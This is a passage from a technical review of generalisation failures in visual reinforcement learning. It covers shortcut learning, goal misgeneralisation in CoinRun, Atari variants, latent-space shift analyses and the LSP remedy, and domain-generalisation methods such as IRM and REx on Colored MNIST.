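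However, network size alone does not reliably predict how well a policy generalises. Song and colleagues trained networks designed for photographs on 100 CoinRun levels, where collecting the coin is worth 10 points. Nearly all of them scored 10 in training. On new levels, AlexNet scored about 3.0 and Inception-ResNet-v2 about 6.5. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so tripling the depth did not improve the score. The new levels also had different layouts, so these scores do not isolate the effect of irrelevant visual changes.

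Theory from supervised learning did little to predict these results. A generalisation bound is a formula that puts an upper limit on the gap using quantities known after training, such as the sizes of the weights. In the linear problem, the bounds that Song and colleagues tried rose steeply with each added layer, while the actual gap fell. When width varied, only one of the products of weight sizes they tested followed the gap. On CoinRun they tried margins, which measure how far a network scores its chosen action above the next best. Margins also failed to explain the benefit of larger networks, possibly because overconfidence in a few situations need not affect the total reward.

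The artificial tasks make one solution too easy. Penalising large weights in the first layer greatly reduces the gap because $f$ and $g_\theta$ always occupy fixed positions in the observation. In a real game, the character and the clouds move across the same pixels, so no fixed set of input weights corresponds only to the background.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Supervised image classifiers have the same weakness, so learning from rewards cannot be its only cause. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a network's reliance on a feature that works on the training data but fails under other conditions.

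Texture is a well-known example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the pictures by shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually identified them by texture. In ordinary photographs both cues indicate the same object, so high accuracy had not revealed which one the networks used.

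Image classifiers can rely on backgrounds in the same way. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs and placed them on other backgrounds. Networks could often guess the class from the background alone, and an unsuitable background could make them misclassify an object they otherwise recognised. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

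The shortcuts in these examples predict well on the training data, but networks may also prefer a feature that is easy to use over one that predicts better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones. The networks could rely on the simple feature alone, even when it was less reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a feature's reliability and its ease of use separately. Linear models showed little bias towards the easier feature, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce that bias.

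The small controller can show how early training favours an easy feature. Suppose the agent observes $(s, 3\xi s)$, where $\xi$ is $+1$ in 95% of training cases and $-1$ in the rest. The first number always determines the right action. The second is three times as large but has the wrong sign in 5% of cases. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, its first step changes the second weight 2.7 times as much as the first.

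Training soon reaches weights of about $(-0.09, -0.28)$, which reduces the average cost by 84%. The action is $-0.92s$ in the common cases, which is nearly right, but $+0.75s$ in the other 5%, which is badly wrong. The remaining error shrinks about 56 times more slowly. A linear policy eventually reaches $(-1, 0)$, consistent with the weak bias Hermann and colleagues found in linear models, but it relies mostly on the worse feature for much of its training. In a deep network, this preference may never disappear.

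### When the shortcut looks like a goal

A policy that relies on the wrong feature can still behave competently. For example, it may avoid every obstacle but go to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

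In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The training levels varied enormously, but going right led to the coin in all of them, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

Moving the coin changes how often each latent state occurs but not how the renderer draws the coin, so it is not strictly a visual shift. As in Sonic, though, the policy fails because two features that always went together in training no longer do.

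Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. In a related maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Letting the cheese vary within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. As with $c = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, training situations that differ only slightly are weak evidence against a shortcut, while a few coins in entirely different places are much stronger evidence.

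An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple policy that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin could therefore achieve nearly all of the trained agent's apparent partial success.

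With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling error. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which their simple policy lacks. Langosco and colleagues made a fairer comparison by estimating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline. The coin may therefore have influenced the policy somewhat, but much less than the direction of travel did.

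Armstrong and colleagues presented a proprietary method from their company. It compared training images with unrewarded images from the test levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin, which illustrates the ambiguity. A person then chose between them, supplying the information that the original rewards had left out. The agent trained further on the test levels with the chosen function and then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so this is not a zero-shot result.

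"Go right" does not fully describe what the agents had learned, because their policy and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from each image. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were high near the end of a level and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Maps of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. When they made the wall passable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases.

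Another maze experiment resembles the test of shape against texture. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. The training reward was equally consistent with collecting yellow things and collecting lines, so whether this is an error depends on what the designer intended.

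A policy can even end up pursuing part of the screen display instead of its intended goal. In a game about opening chests with keys, Langosco and colleagues trained agents where keys were scarce and tested them where keys were plentiful. The agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. Some spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they already had.

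### Atari games that became easier for people

A drop in performance is less informative if the new task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. Most of them should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The software can recolour, stop or remove an object by changing values in the emulated console's memory.

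To check this, Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 of the games, with a final sample of 128 participants. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or 40 million for some that received simplified images of the objects. In the table, IMPALA is a learning algorithm used with its own network.

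| Game and change | Type of change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | Visual | −2.8 to −0.9 | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | Visual | 8.4 to 10.3 | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | Gameplay | −15.2 to −12.2 | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | Gameplay | 17.7 to 35.8 | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 |
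| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | Gameplay | 460 to 2,431 | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 |

The scores are averages that leave out unusually high and low episodes. Only the Boxing and Breakout changes in the table are purely visual. These two changes eliminated nearly all of PPO's advantage over random play, which scores about 1 in both games, while people did no worse.

Some of the other variations that look purely visual also change the game itself. One Asterix variation, for instance, replaces the hero with his friend Obelix. Random play scores about 2,060 in this variation instead of 220, a difference that a purely visual change could not cause.

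Blüml and colleagues also tested agents on colour changes without a human comparison. Black cars in Freeway reduced PPO's score from 31 to 25. In River Raid, a colour change reduced PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 that random play earned on the same variation. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did test people on Freeway. When all the cars were a single colour, PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6, while people's average score rose from 21.7 to 29.3. That human average may come from as few as three players. A PPO agent trained on the recoloured game scored 32.7, so the new colours hadn't made the game harder to learn.

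People always played the variation last, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Each game also had few players, and the uncertainty for Boxing runs from −7 to 6. It is therefore safer to conclude that people coped with the red player than that they improved. They were much weaker than the agents at the original Boxing and Breakout, so the comparison shows how well people and agents keep their skill when the game changes, but is of little use for judging who plays better.

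Blüml and colleagues picked 15 variations on which most agents did badly and people were likely to do well, rather than a random sample. The results therefore show that such failures exist in many games, but not how common they are among all possible changes.

### Failing to perceive, or following the wrong feature

Two faults can produce these losses. A policy may depend on the right object but fail to recognise it in a new colour, or it may recognise everything but act on a feature that only happened to coincide with the goal during training.

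In Breakout, the PPO policy seems to have failed to recognise the paddle and ball when their colour changed. It scored 391 in the original game and 413 when the wall of blocks was red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The policy was evidently sensitive to the objects that matter most in the game, but it identified them by a particular shade. These PPO agents saw the screen in greyscale, so the new colour reached the network only as a change in brightness. It may also have reduced the contrast between the objects and their surroundings, but Blüml and colleagues did not test this separately.

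Blüml and colleagues removed the need to recognise colours by testing agents that receive masks, black-and-white images marking where the objects are. With a red paddle and ball in Breakout, these agents scored 256, compared with 259 in the original colours. In Boxing they scored 96 with either colour. Because agents given the objects' positions play about as well after the colour change, the ordinary agents' drops in score in these two games come from how they process the image.

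The masks did not help when the cars in Freeway were stopped, and the score fell from 33 to 0. The masks gave the agents all the positions they needed to cross a road of stationary cars. Their policy had presumably come to depend on the cars' movement, though the experiment doesn't show how.

Pong is the clearest example of a policy depending on the wrong feature. In the original game, the computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, so the position of its paddle indicates the ball's height. In a modified version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so its paddle no longer gives this information. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, even though every object looked the same. The mask agents dropped only from 19 to 12 and IMPALA from 9 to 6, so agents trained on Pong don't all rely on the opponent to the same degree.

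The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. The ordinary agents scored almost nothing once the monkeys and coconuts were removed, even though the player could now safely reach the joey, the baby kangaroo it must rescue. Blüml and colleagues see this as a misplaced priority, since the agents had learned to earn points by fighting. But Delfosse and colleagues trained a PPO agent directly on the safe version for 10 million frames, and it also scored 0. Without enemies to punch, the agent may rarely come across any reward. An agent's failure on an easier game is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut if another agent can learn that game from scratch, as happened with Pong and the recoloured Freeway.

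Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost competence. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were maximising some reward function with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule from observations to actions. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the true reward is still low, the policy counts as misgeneralising its goal. In a small grid world, a simulated agent that walked straight to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation requires a list of plausible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

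Saliency maps are much easier to produce, but they don't show how a policy uses the features they highlight. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which is also what one would expect from a policy that follows the ball correctly. They can show that the opponent's paddle affects the output, but not that the policy uses it to estimate where the ball is. Researchers discovered this reliance only by hiding the opponent or changing how it moved, after which the agents stopped returning the ball.

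## How a changed image becomes a wrong action

A saliency map relates an image directly to the network's output, without showing the steps in between. Most image policies have two parts. An encoder, usually a convolutional network, turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector $z$. A smaller network, the policy head, then turns $z$ into an action. The latent vector $z$ is the network's summary of the image, whereas the latent state $s$ is the true situation in the environment.

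Zelezetsky and colleagues built a platform game, LSP-Env, to study what happens to $z$ when only the picture changes. The encoder reduces a 64 by 64 pixel image from 12,288 numbers to 256. The head has two hidden layers and outputs two numbers, a running speed and a jump force.

Suppose only the background changes. The first layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so its outputs change wherever the new background is visible. Later layers cancel some of these changes, and the rest move the latent vector from $z$ to $z + \Delta z$. The head's weights are the same, so the action can change only because of $\Delta z$. With the simplest head, a weighted sum $a = w \cdot z$, the action changes by $w \cdot \Delta z$. A small shift in a direction the head is sensitive to can therefore change the action a lot, while a large shift at right angles to $w$ has no effect.

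### One image policy, two policies on the state

Whatever happens inside the network, the outcome is the same as if the agent had switched to a different policy on the latent state. Cherepanov and colleagues prove this for any fixed image policy without memory. For a finite set of images, the policy on the state is

$$\pi_O(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O(o \mid s).$$

The probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ is the average of its probabilities of choosing $a$ for each image the renderer might produce in $s$, weighted by how likely each image is. With infinitely many images, an integral replaces the sum.

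An example game has two states, one with a gap ahead and one with solid ground ahead. The background is always black in training. At test time, each frame's background is dark purple or light purple with equal probability. The table gives a policy's probability of jumping.

| Latent state | Black | Dark purple | Light purple | Average at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ahead | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
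| Solid ground ahead | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If both states are equally common and each right choice earns one point, the policy earns 0.95 points per step in training and 0.60 in testing. An agent that saw the state directly would also earn 0.60 if it jumped 50% of the time at gaps and 30% of the time on solid ground.

The equivalence holds over whole episodes because the image affects later states only through the action. Averaging over images therefore leaves the probability of every sequence of states and actions unchanged, so distance, success rate and return are unchanged too. The generalisation gap is then the difference in return between two policies that act on the state, $\pi_{O_{\text{train}}}$ and $\pi_{O_{\text{test}}}$, in the same game.

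The theorem requires the renderer to draw each image independently, given the state. Suppose the agent has to jump two gaps, and clears each with probability 0.8 under one shade of purple and 0.2 under another, equally likely shade. If the shade is redrawn at each gap, the agent clears both with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If one shade lasts for the whole episode, the probability is $(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)/2 = 0.34$. In that case, the theorem applies to each shade separately, and we have to average the returns rather than the policies, which is how Cherepanov and colleagues define performance over several backgrounds.

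They describe the theorem as "purely representational". It holds for every memoryless network and every visual shift, including one that hides the gap completely. It therefore doesn't explain why purple lowers the jump probability from 0.95 to 0.50, or show whether a better policy could have avoided this. The answers depend on what the encoder does with the new image.

### Where the latent vectors move

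Zelezetsky and colleagues trained an agent with one fixed appearance and then froze its encoder. They collected latent vectors from training images, in which the agent's position and the layout varied, and from test images, in which the state stayed fixed while the background, the distractors or the agent's appearance varied.

They compared the two sets using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the training vectors vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to it, and so on. The training vectors have variance $\lambda_i$ along each direction $v_i$. The first of the 256 directions accounted for about 60% of the training variance, and the first ten for more than 88%.

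For each direction, they measured how far the mean of the latent vectors moved between training and test, $\Delta\mu_i$. The share of the shift that lies in the top ten directions is

$$E_\mu^{10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} (\Delta\mu_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{256} (\Delta\mu_i)^2}.$$

They calculated the same share for changes in variance.

| What changes | Share of the mean shift in the top ten | Share of the variance shift in the top ten |
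|---|---|---|
| Background | 87.5% | Nearly all |
| Distractors | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Agent appearance | 85.2% | 99.4% |

A shift spread evenly over all directions would put only about 4% in the top ten directions, so unseen images mostly moved the latent vectors along directions in which the vectors already varied during training. Zelezetsky and colleagues also fitted principal components to the test vectors alone and found that the main directions were almost the same as in training.

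The variance column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure squares absolute changes in variance. If one direction has a hundredth of another's variance and both variances double, the first counts for only a ten-thousandth as much. The mean shift may not be entirely visual. The training vectors come from many states and the test vectors from one fixed state, so their means would differ even if the appearance hadn't changed, and that difference would naturally lie along the training directions. Comparing the same states under both appearances would show how much of the shift is visual.

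Zelezetsky and colleagues also measured the size of the shift: how far, on average, the training values would have to move along each of the top ten directions to match the test values. Weighted by variance, the distance was about 0.60 training standard deviations. Changes in the mean accounted for about 67% of it, changes in spread for 7%, and other changes in the shape of the distribution for 25%.

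They conclude that the head receives vectors from regions that were rare in training. But a shift of 0.60 standard deviations is well within the usual range for any single direction, so the combination of values may be what is unfamiliar. Alternatively, the shifted vector may resemble one that the encoder produces in another state. The head would then choose an action suited to that state, such as jumping as if the gap were closer. The statistics don't distinguish between these explanations.

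### Tests with videos and a different encoder

The pattern also appeared outside the platform game, in two Distracting Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds: balancing a pole and making a simulated cheetah run. At all three difficulty levels, the top ten directions of a task-trained convolutional encoder captured 94 to 98% of the mean shift and almost all of the variance shift.

Zelezetsky and colleagues then tried DINOv2, a large vision network with a different architecture, pretrained on general images rather than on the task. In a robotic door-opening task with video backgrounds, its top ten directions captured about 99% of the variance shift. On the pole and cheetah tasks they captured 94 to 98% at the easy level, but stronger videos increasingly moved the vectors in other directions. The task-trained encoder was less affected, perhaps because it had learned to respond mainly to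 what mattered for the task.

The pattern also weakened in the platform game when the researchers inverted every colour, or changed the background, distractors and agent together. Both changes produced variation outside the main training directions. How an encoder responds to a new background is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to other visual changes.

Encoders differ in how far their latent vectors move when an image changes. *GaussFly* (2026), a study of vision-based flight, plotted these vectors before and after image changes. Those of an ordinary PPO policy scattered, while those of an encoder trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of an image stayed close together. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes an encoder whose vectors barely moved when the background changed but did move when the task state changed. In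 a robot-arm reaching task, this encoder also grouped scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target, because the same actions solve them.

### Does the shift cause the failure?

A latent shift that accompanies a failure may not be its cause. A more direct test is to undo the shift without changing the policy head, as Yoneda, Yang and colleagues did in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021). They recorded latent vectors in the training environment, then adjusted only the encoder in the changed environment, without using rewards. They trained the encoder until a second network could no longer tell its new vectors from the recorded ones. They also required actions to lead from one vector to the next by the same rules as in the training environment.

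Training the encoder on images from the test environment improved performance under changes to colour, background and camera pose. The head didn't change, so the improvement came from the different vectors the encoder gave it, and the head must still have contained a useful policy. This is strong evidence that the latent shift caused at least part of the drop in performance. The method isn't zero-shot, because the encoder learns from test images.

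Matching the overall distribution of vectors does not guarantee correct actions. If an encoder swapped the vectors for "gap on the left" and "gap on the right", and both were equally common, the distribution would be unchanged but every turn would be wrong. The requirement about actions helps rule out such swaps. *RePo* (2023) warns that matching the distributions may also be impossible, for instance because a failing policy may visit different states from a successful one. Yoneda and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting data with random actions in both environments.

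In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a robot's camera images stay the same and a learned correction moves the latent vector instead. With moderate corrections, a frozen action generator produced better actions. Larger corrections moved the vector further from the training data, and the actions became less meaningful. A latent shift can therefore help or harm, depending on its direction and size.

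### Training the head to tolerate the shift

Zelezetsky and colleagues' remedy, Latent Space Perturbation (LSP), adds noise to the latent vector during training. It works as follows:

1. Collect recent latent vectors from training images and compute their leading directions $v_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$.
2. Choose a noise strength $p_i$ for each direction, up to a maximum $p_{\max}$. The strength can stay constant or vary over the course of training.
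3. Draw a random number $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution for each direction and form the altered vector
$$\hat z = z + \sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\varepsilon_i\, v_i.$$
4. Compute the action from $\hat z$ and update the policy in the usual way. Recalculate the directions at regular intervals, since the encoder is still learning.

With $p_i = 0.9$, the noise along direction $i$ has 0.9 times the standard deviation in the training data. The method used four directions in LSP-Env but only the first in Procgen and the door task.

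The simple head $a = w \cdot z$ shows what the noise does. If training minimises the squared error of the action, the noise adds an average cost of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i^2 \lambda_i (w \cdot v_i)^2.$$

Training can reduce the loss added by the noise only by making the head less sensitive to the noisy directions. This makes any movement along those directions less harmful, even though the noise doesn't imitate the measured shift. The noise has a mean of zero, while the shift was mostly a change in the mean.

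These directions may also carry useful information, such as the agent's position. In LSP-Env, performance peaked at a noise strength of about 0.9, where average return was up to 20% higher than without LSP. Adding noise of a fixed size in all 256 directions reduced performance. Zelezetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions matter, but the comparison changed the amount of noise as well as its direction.

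PPO with LSP had a higher final test reward and a smaller generalisation gap than plain PPO on each of five Procgen games. It was clearly the best of ten methods on Bigfish and level with SGQN on Plunder, but on Heist it was well behind CTRL, a method that gives the encoder an additional training task. The researchers used the best noise strength and schedule for each game, which may overstate LSP's benefit. Procgen's test levels also change the layout as well as the appearance.

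The two robot tasks from RL-ViGen used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. On the door-opening task, average reward under the visual shift was about 20 with LSP and 13 without it. On the block-lifting task, LSP also did much better than plain SAC, which declined after an early peak. With inverted colours or several changes at once, LSP still beat SAC in LSP-Env, but its advantage shrank as more of the shift fell outside the training directions.

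### A bound on the loss

If the encoder's output hardly changes, one would expect the policy to lose little. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a formula. Let $\phi$ be the encoder and $f(o)$ the altered version of image $o$. They assume that for every image

$$\|\phi(f(o)) - \phi(o)\| \le \varrho,$$

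so $\varrho$ is the largest distance the alteration can move a latent vector. They also make smoothness assumptions, known as Lipschitz conditions, which limit how fast an output can change with its input. A latent shift of size $d$ changes the head's action by at most $L_\pi d$, and a change of size $d$ in the action changes the immediate reward by at most $L_r d$. The encoder and the dynamics must be smooth too.

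For a purely visual shift and a fixed policy, their bound on the difference in return over steps $0$ to $T$ reduces to

$$|J_{\text{test}} - J_{\text{train}}| \le L_r L_\pi\, \varrho\, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T+1}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The action changes by at most $L_\pi \varrho$ at each step, so the reward changes by at most $L_r L_\pi \varrho$. The fraction is the sum of the discount weights over all steps. With $L_r = 1$, $L_\pi = 0.5$, $\varrho = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the limit is about 10 points. The full theorem also has terms for changed dynamics, different starting states and a limited number of training episodes.

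The proof has a serious gap because it compares the rewards for the original and altered actions on the same sequence of states, while in a real episode a different action leads to different later states. If the reward depends only on where the agent is, then $L_r = 0$ and the bound predicts no loss, yet an agent that walks the wrong way because of the new background will lose reward. The bound is valid for a recorded sequence of states, but it doesn't limit the loss when the agent chooses its own actions and errors can build up.

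Lyu and colleagues tested their account with six algorithms from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. They recorded episodes in the plain scene, then changed the colours or inserted video backgrounds while keeping the states the same. They measured how much the latent vector and the action changed between matched images. On the walking and finger-spinning tasks, DrQ, which trains on slightly shifted images, usually had the largest changes in both and also generalised worst. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, three methods known to generalise better, mostly had small changes.

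This pattern fits the theory, but the algorithms differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that latent distance caused the difference in performance. The check of the smoothness assumption is weaker still, because it could not have failed. It found that a finite constant limited the change in action relative to the change in latent vector across 10,000 sampled pairs, but any finite sample of distinct vectors has such a constant. The size of the constant is more useful. On the altered walking images, the largest ratio of squared changes was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G, which suggests that DrQ's head was more sensitive.

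### Is a small latent distance sufficient or necessary?

If the latent vector doesn't move, the head receives the same input and the action stays the same. But even a small movement can change the action a lot if the head is sensitive. On a task where a simulated figure has to stand up, DrQ's latent vectors moved less than those of SVEA and PIE-G under strong colour changes and hard videos, but its actions changed more. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing algorithms by the change in action instead.

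Raw distances are also unreliable because each encoder has its own scale. Doubling every number in the latent vector and halving the head's first-layer weights leaves every action unchanged but doubles $\varrho$. Encoders can also arrange the same information differently. *R3L* (2024) combines encoders and controllers trained with different background colours by first expressing the latent vectors in a shared form. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead estimates a linear map with an offset from one latent space to the other. A large distance between two encoders' outputs can thus reflect a difference in format rather than lost information.

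The action can also stay the same when the latent vector moves a long way. If $z = (z_1, z_2)$ and the head computes $a = z_1$, moving $z_2$ by 100 units does not change the action. Zelezetsky and colleagues found a less extreme case in a trained network. In the Procgen game Dodgeball, they moved the latent vector by 0.9 standard deviations along its leading direction and compared the action probabilities before and after. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was only 0.005, so on average at most about 5 percentage points of probability moved between actions. In Heist the divergence was 0.062, which allows up to about 18 points.

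A small latent distance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good performance. The change in action affects performance more directly, but its average can also be misleading because some errors matter more than others. Running at a slightly different speed may have almost no effect on open ground, but just before a jump it can leave the character stuck.

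## What supervised learning has found about generalising to unseen domains

The small controller described earlier found the right weights only when its training levels conflicted. Domain generalisation applies the same idea to labelled data. If a feature's relation to the label is the same in several training domains, it will probably be the same in a new one. A predictor should ignore features whose relation to the label varies between training domains.

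*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. ERM pools the photographs, so it can't use this difference.

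The clue exists only if the association between background and label differs across the training domains. If 85% of cows stood on grass in both countries, grass would look as stable as the animal's shape.

### Colour and shape in Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits mentioned earlier, puts numbers on this problem. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but Arjovsky and colleagues flip the label at random in 25% of cases. They then give each label its own colour, except in a certain share of cases where they use the other colour. That share is 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% at test. Two simple rules would therefore be right this often:

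| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

When shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, colour is more often right. The best strategy for ERM is therefore to always follow colour, which gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Since no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training, the network must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels.

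### One classifier for every domain

IRM divides a predictor into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that works on the extracted features. With $R^e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The constraint requires $w$ to be the best classifier for these features in each training domain separately. Using colour violates it because the best classifier would give colour more weight in the second domain than in the first.

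Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every domain again after each change to the features. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, which fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

The gradient measures how the loss in domain $e$ would change if all the network's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. For the usual loss functions, a gradient of zero means that no such rescaling would reduce that loss. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

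A simplified Colored MNIST illustrates this, with the label, shape and colour each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and squared error as the loss. A predictor that multiplies the colour by $b$ has the gradient $2b(b - 0.6)$ in the first training domain and $2b(b - 0.8)$ in the second. The best colour weight is therefore 0.6 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, and only a weight of zero removes the penalty in both. The best shape weight is 0.5 in both domains, so the penalty is zero in both at that weight.

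The colour predictor with the compromise weight of 0.7 has a total squared error of 1.02 over the two domains, compared with 1.50 for the shape predictor. The penalty adds about $0.039\lambda$ to the total for this colour predictor, so the shape predictor has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.

In the experiment, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM removed most of the dependence on colour but also greatly reduced training accuracy.

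### Matching features, protecting the worst domain and extrapolating

An older approach makes the features similar across domains. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to predict an image's domain from its features, while the feature extractor learns to produce features that make this prediction inaccurate. CORAL, a simpler method, matches the mean and covariance of the features in each domain.

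Features that look alike across domains can still relate differently to the label in each one. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red in every domain, so colour alone does not help the network guess the domain, and the test does not exclude it. A version that compares domains separately for each label would detect the change in how colour relates to the label, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle solve this dataset as well as IRM.

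Matching feature distributions across domains can also remove useful information. Suppose 30% of the animals are cows in one country and 70% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both countries, the classifier must label the same share of animals as cows in each, so its average error across the two is at least 20%, even if every photograph is clear.

Group-robust training (group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever training domain is currently worst, which protects domains that contribute little data. On Colored MNIST, it still produces models that favour colour over shape, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time even in the training domain where it is less reliable, compared with 75% for shape. The method protects against shifts to mixtures of the training domains, but the test domain is not such a mixture.

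Risk extrapolation, or REx, reaches beyond these mixtures. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, combine the training losses with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. The colour rule has error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 in the training domains. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the combined error is

$$1.5 \times 0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.25.$$

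This is the error the colour rule would have in an imagined domain where colour is wrong 25% of the time. The shape rule also has an error of 0.25 there, and with more extreme weights it has a lower error than the colour rule.

Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version more stable in practice. It penalises the variance of the training losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).$$

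If the loss is the error rate, the colour rule has a summed loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a summed loss of 0.50 and no variance. The shape rule therefore gives the lower objective when $\beta$ is above 80. The experiments used a different loss but had the same result. The methods that penalised differences between domains mostly stopped relying on colour, while the others did not.

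| Method on Colored MNIST | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group-robust training | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| REx with the variance penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

REx did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colours also changed between the training domains, but it was sensitive to its settings. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalances, IRM never did better than chance, and REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on what was imbalanced. REx also has a weakness when the labels in one domain are noisier, because the losses can then be equal only if the predictor does worse than it could in the cleaner domain.

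### How many training domains IRM needs

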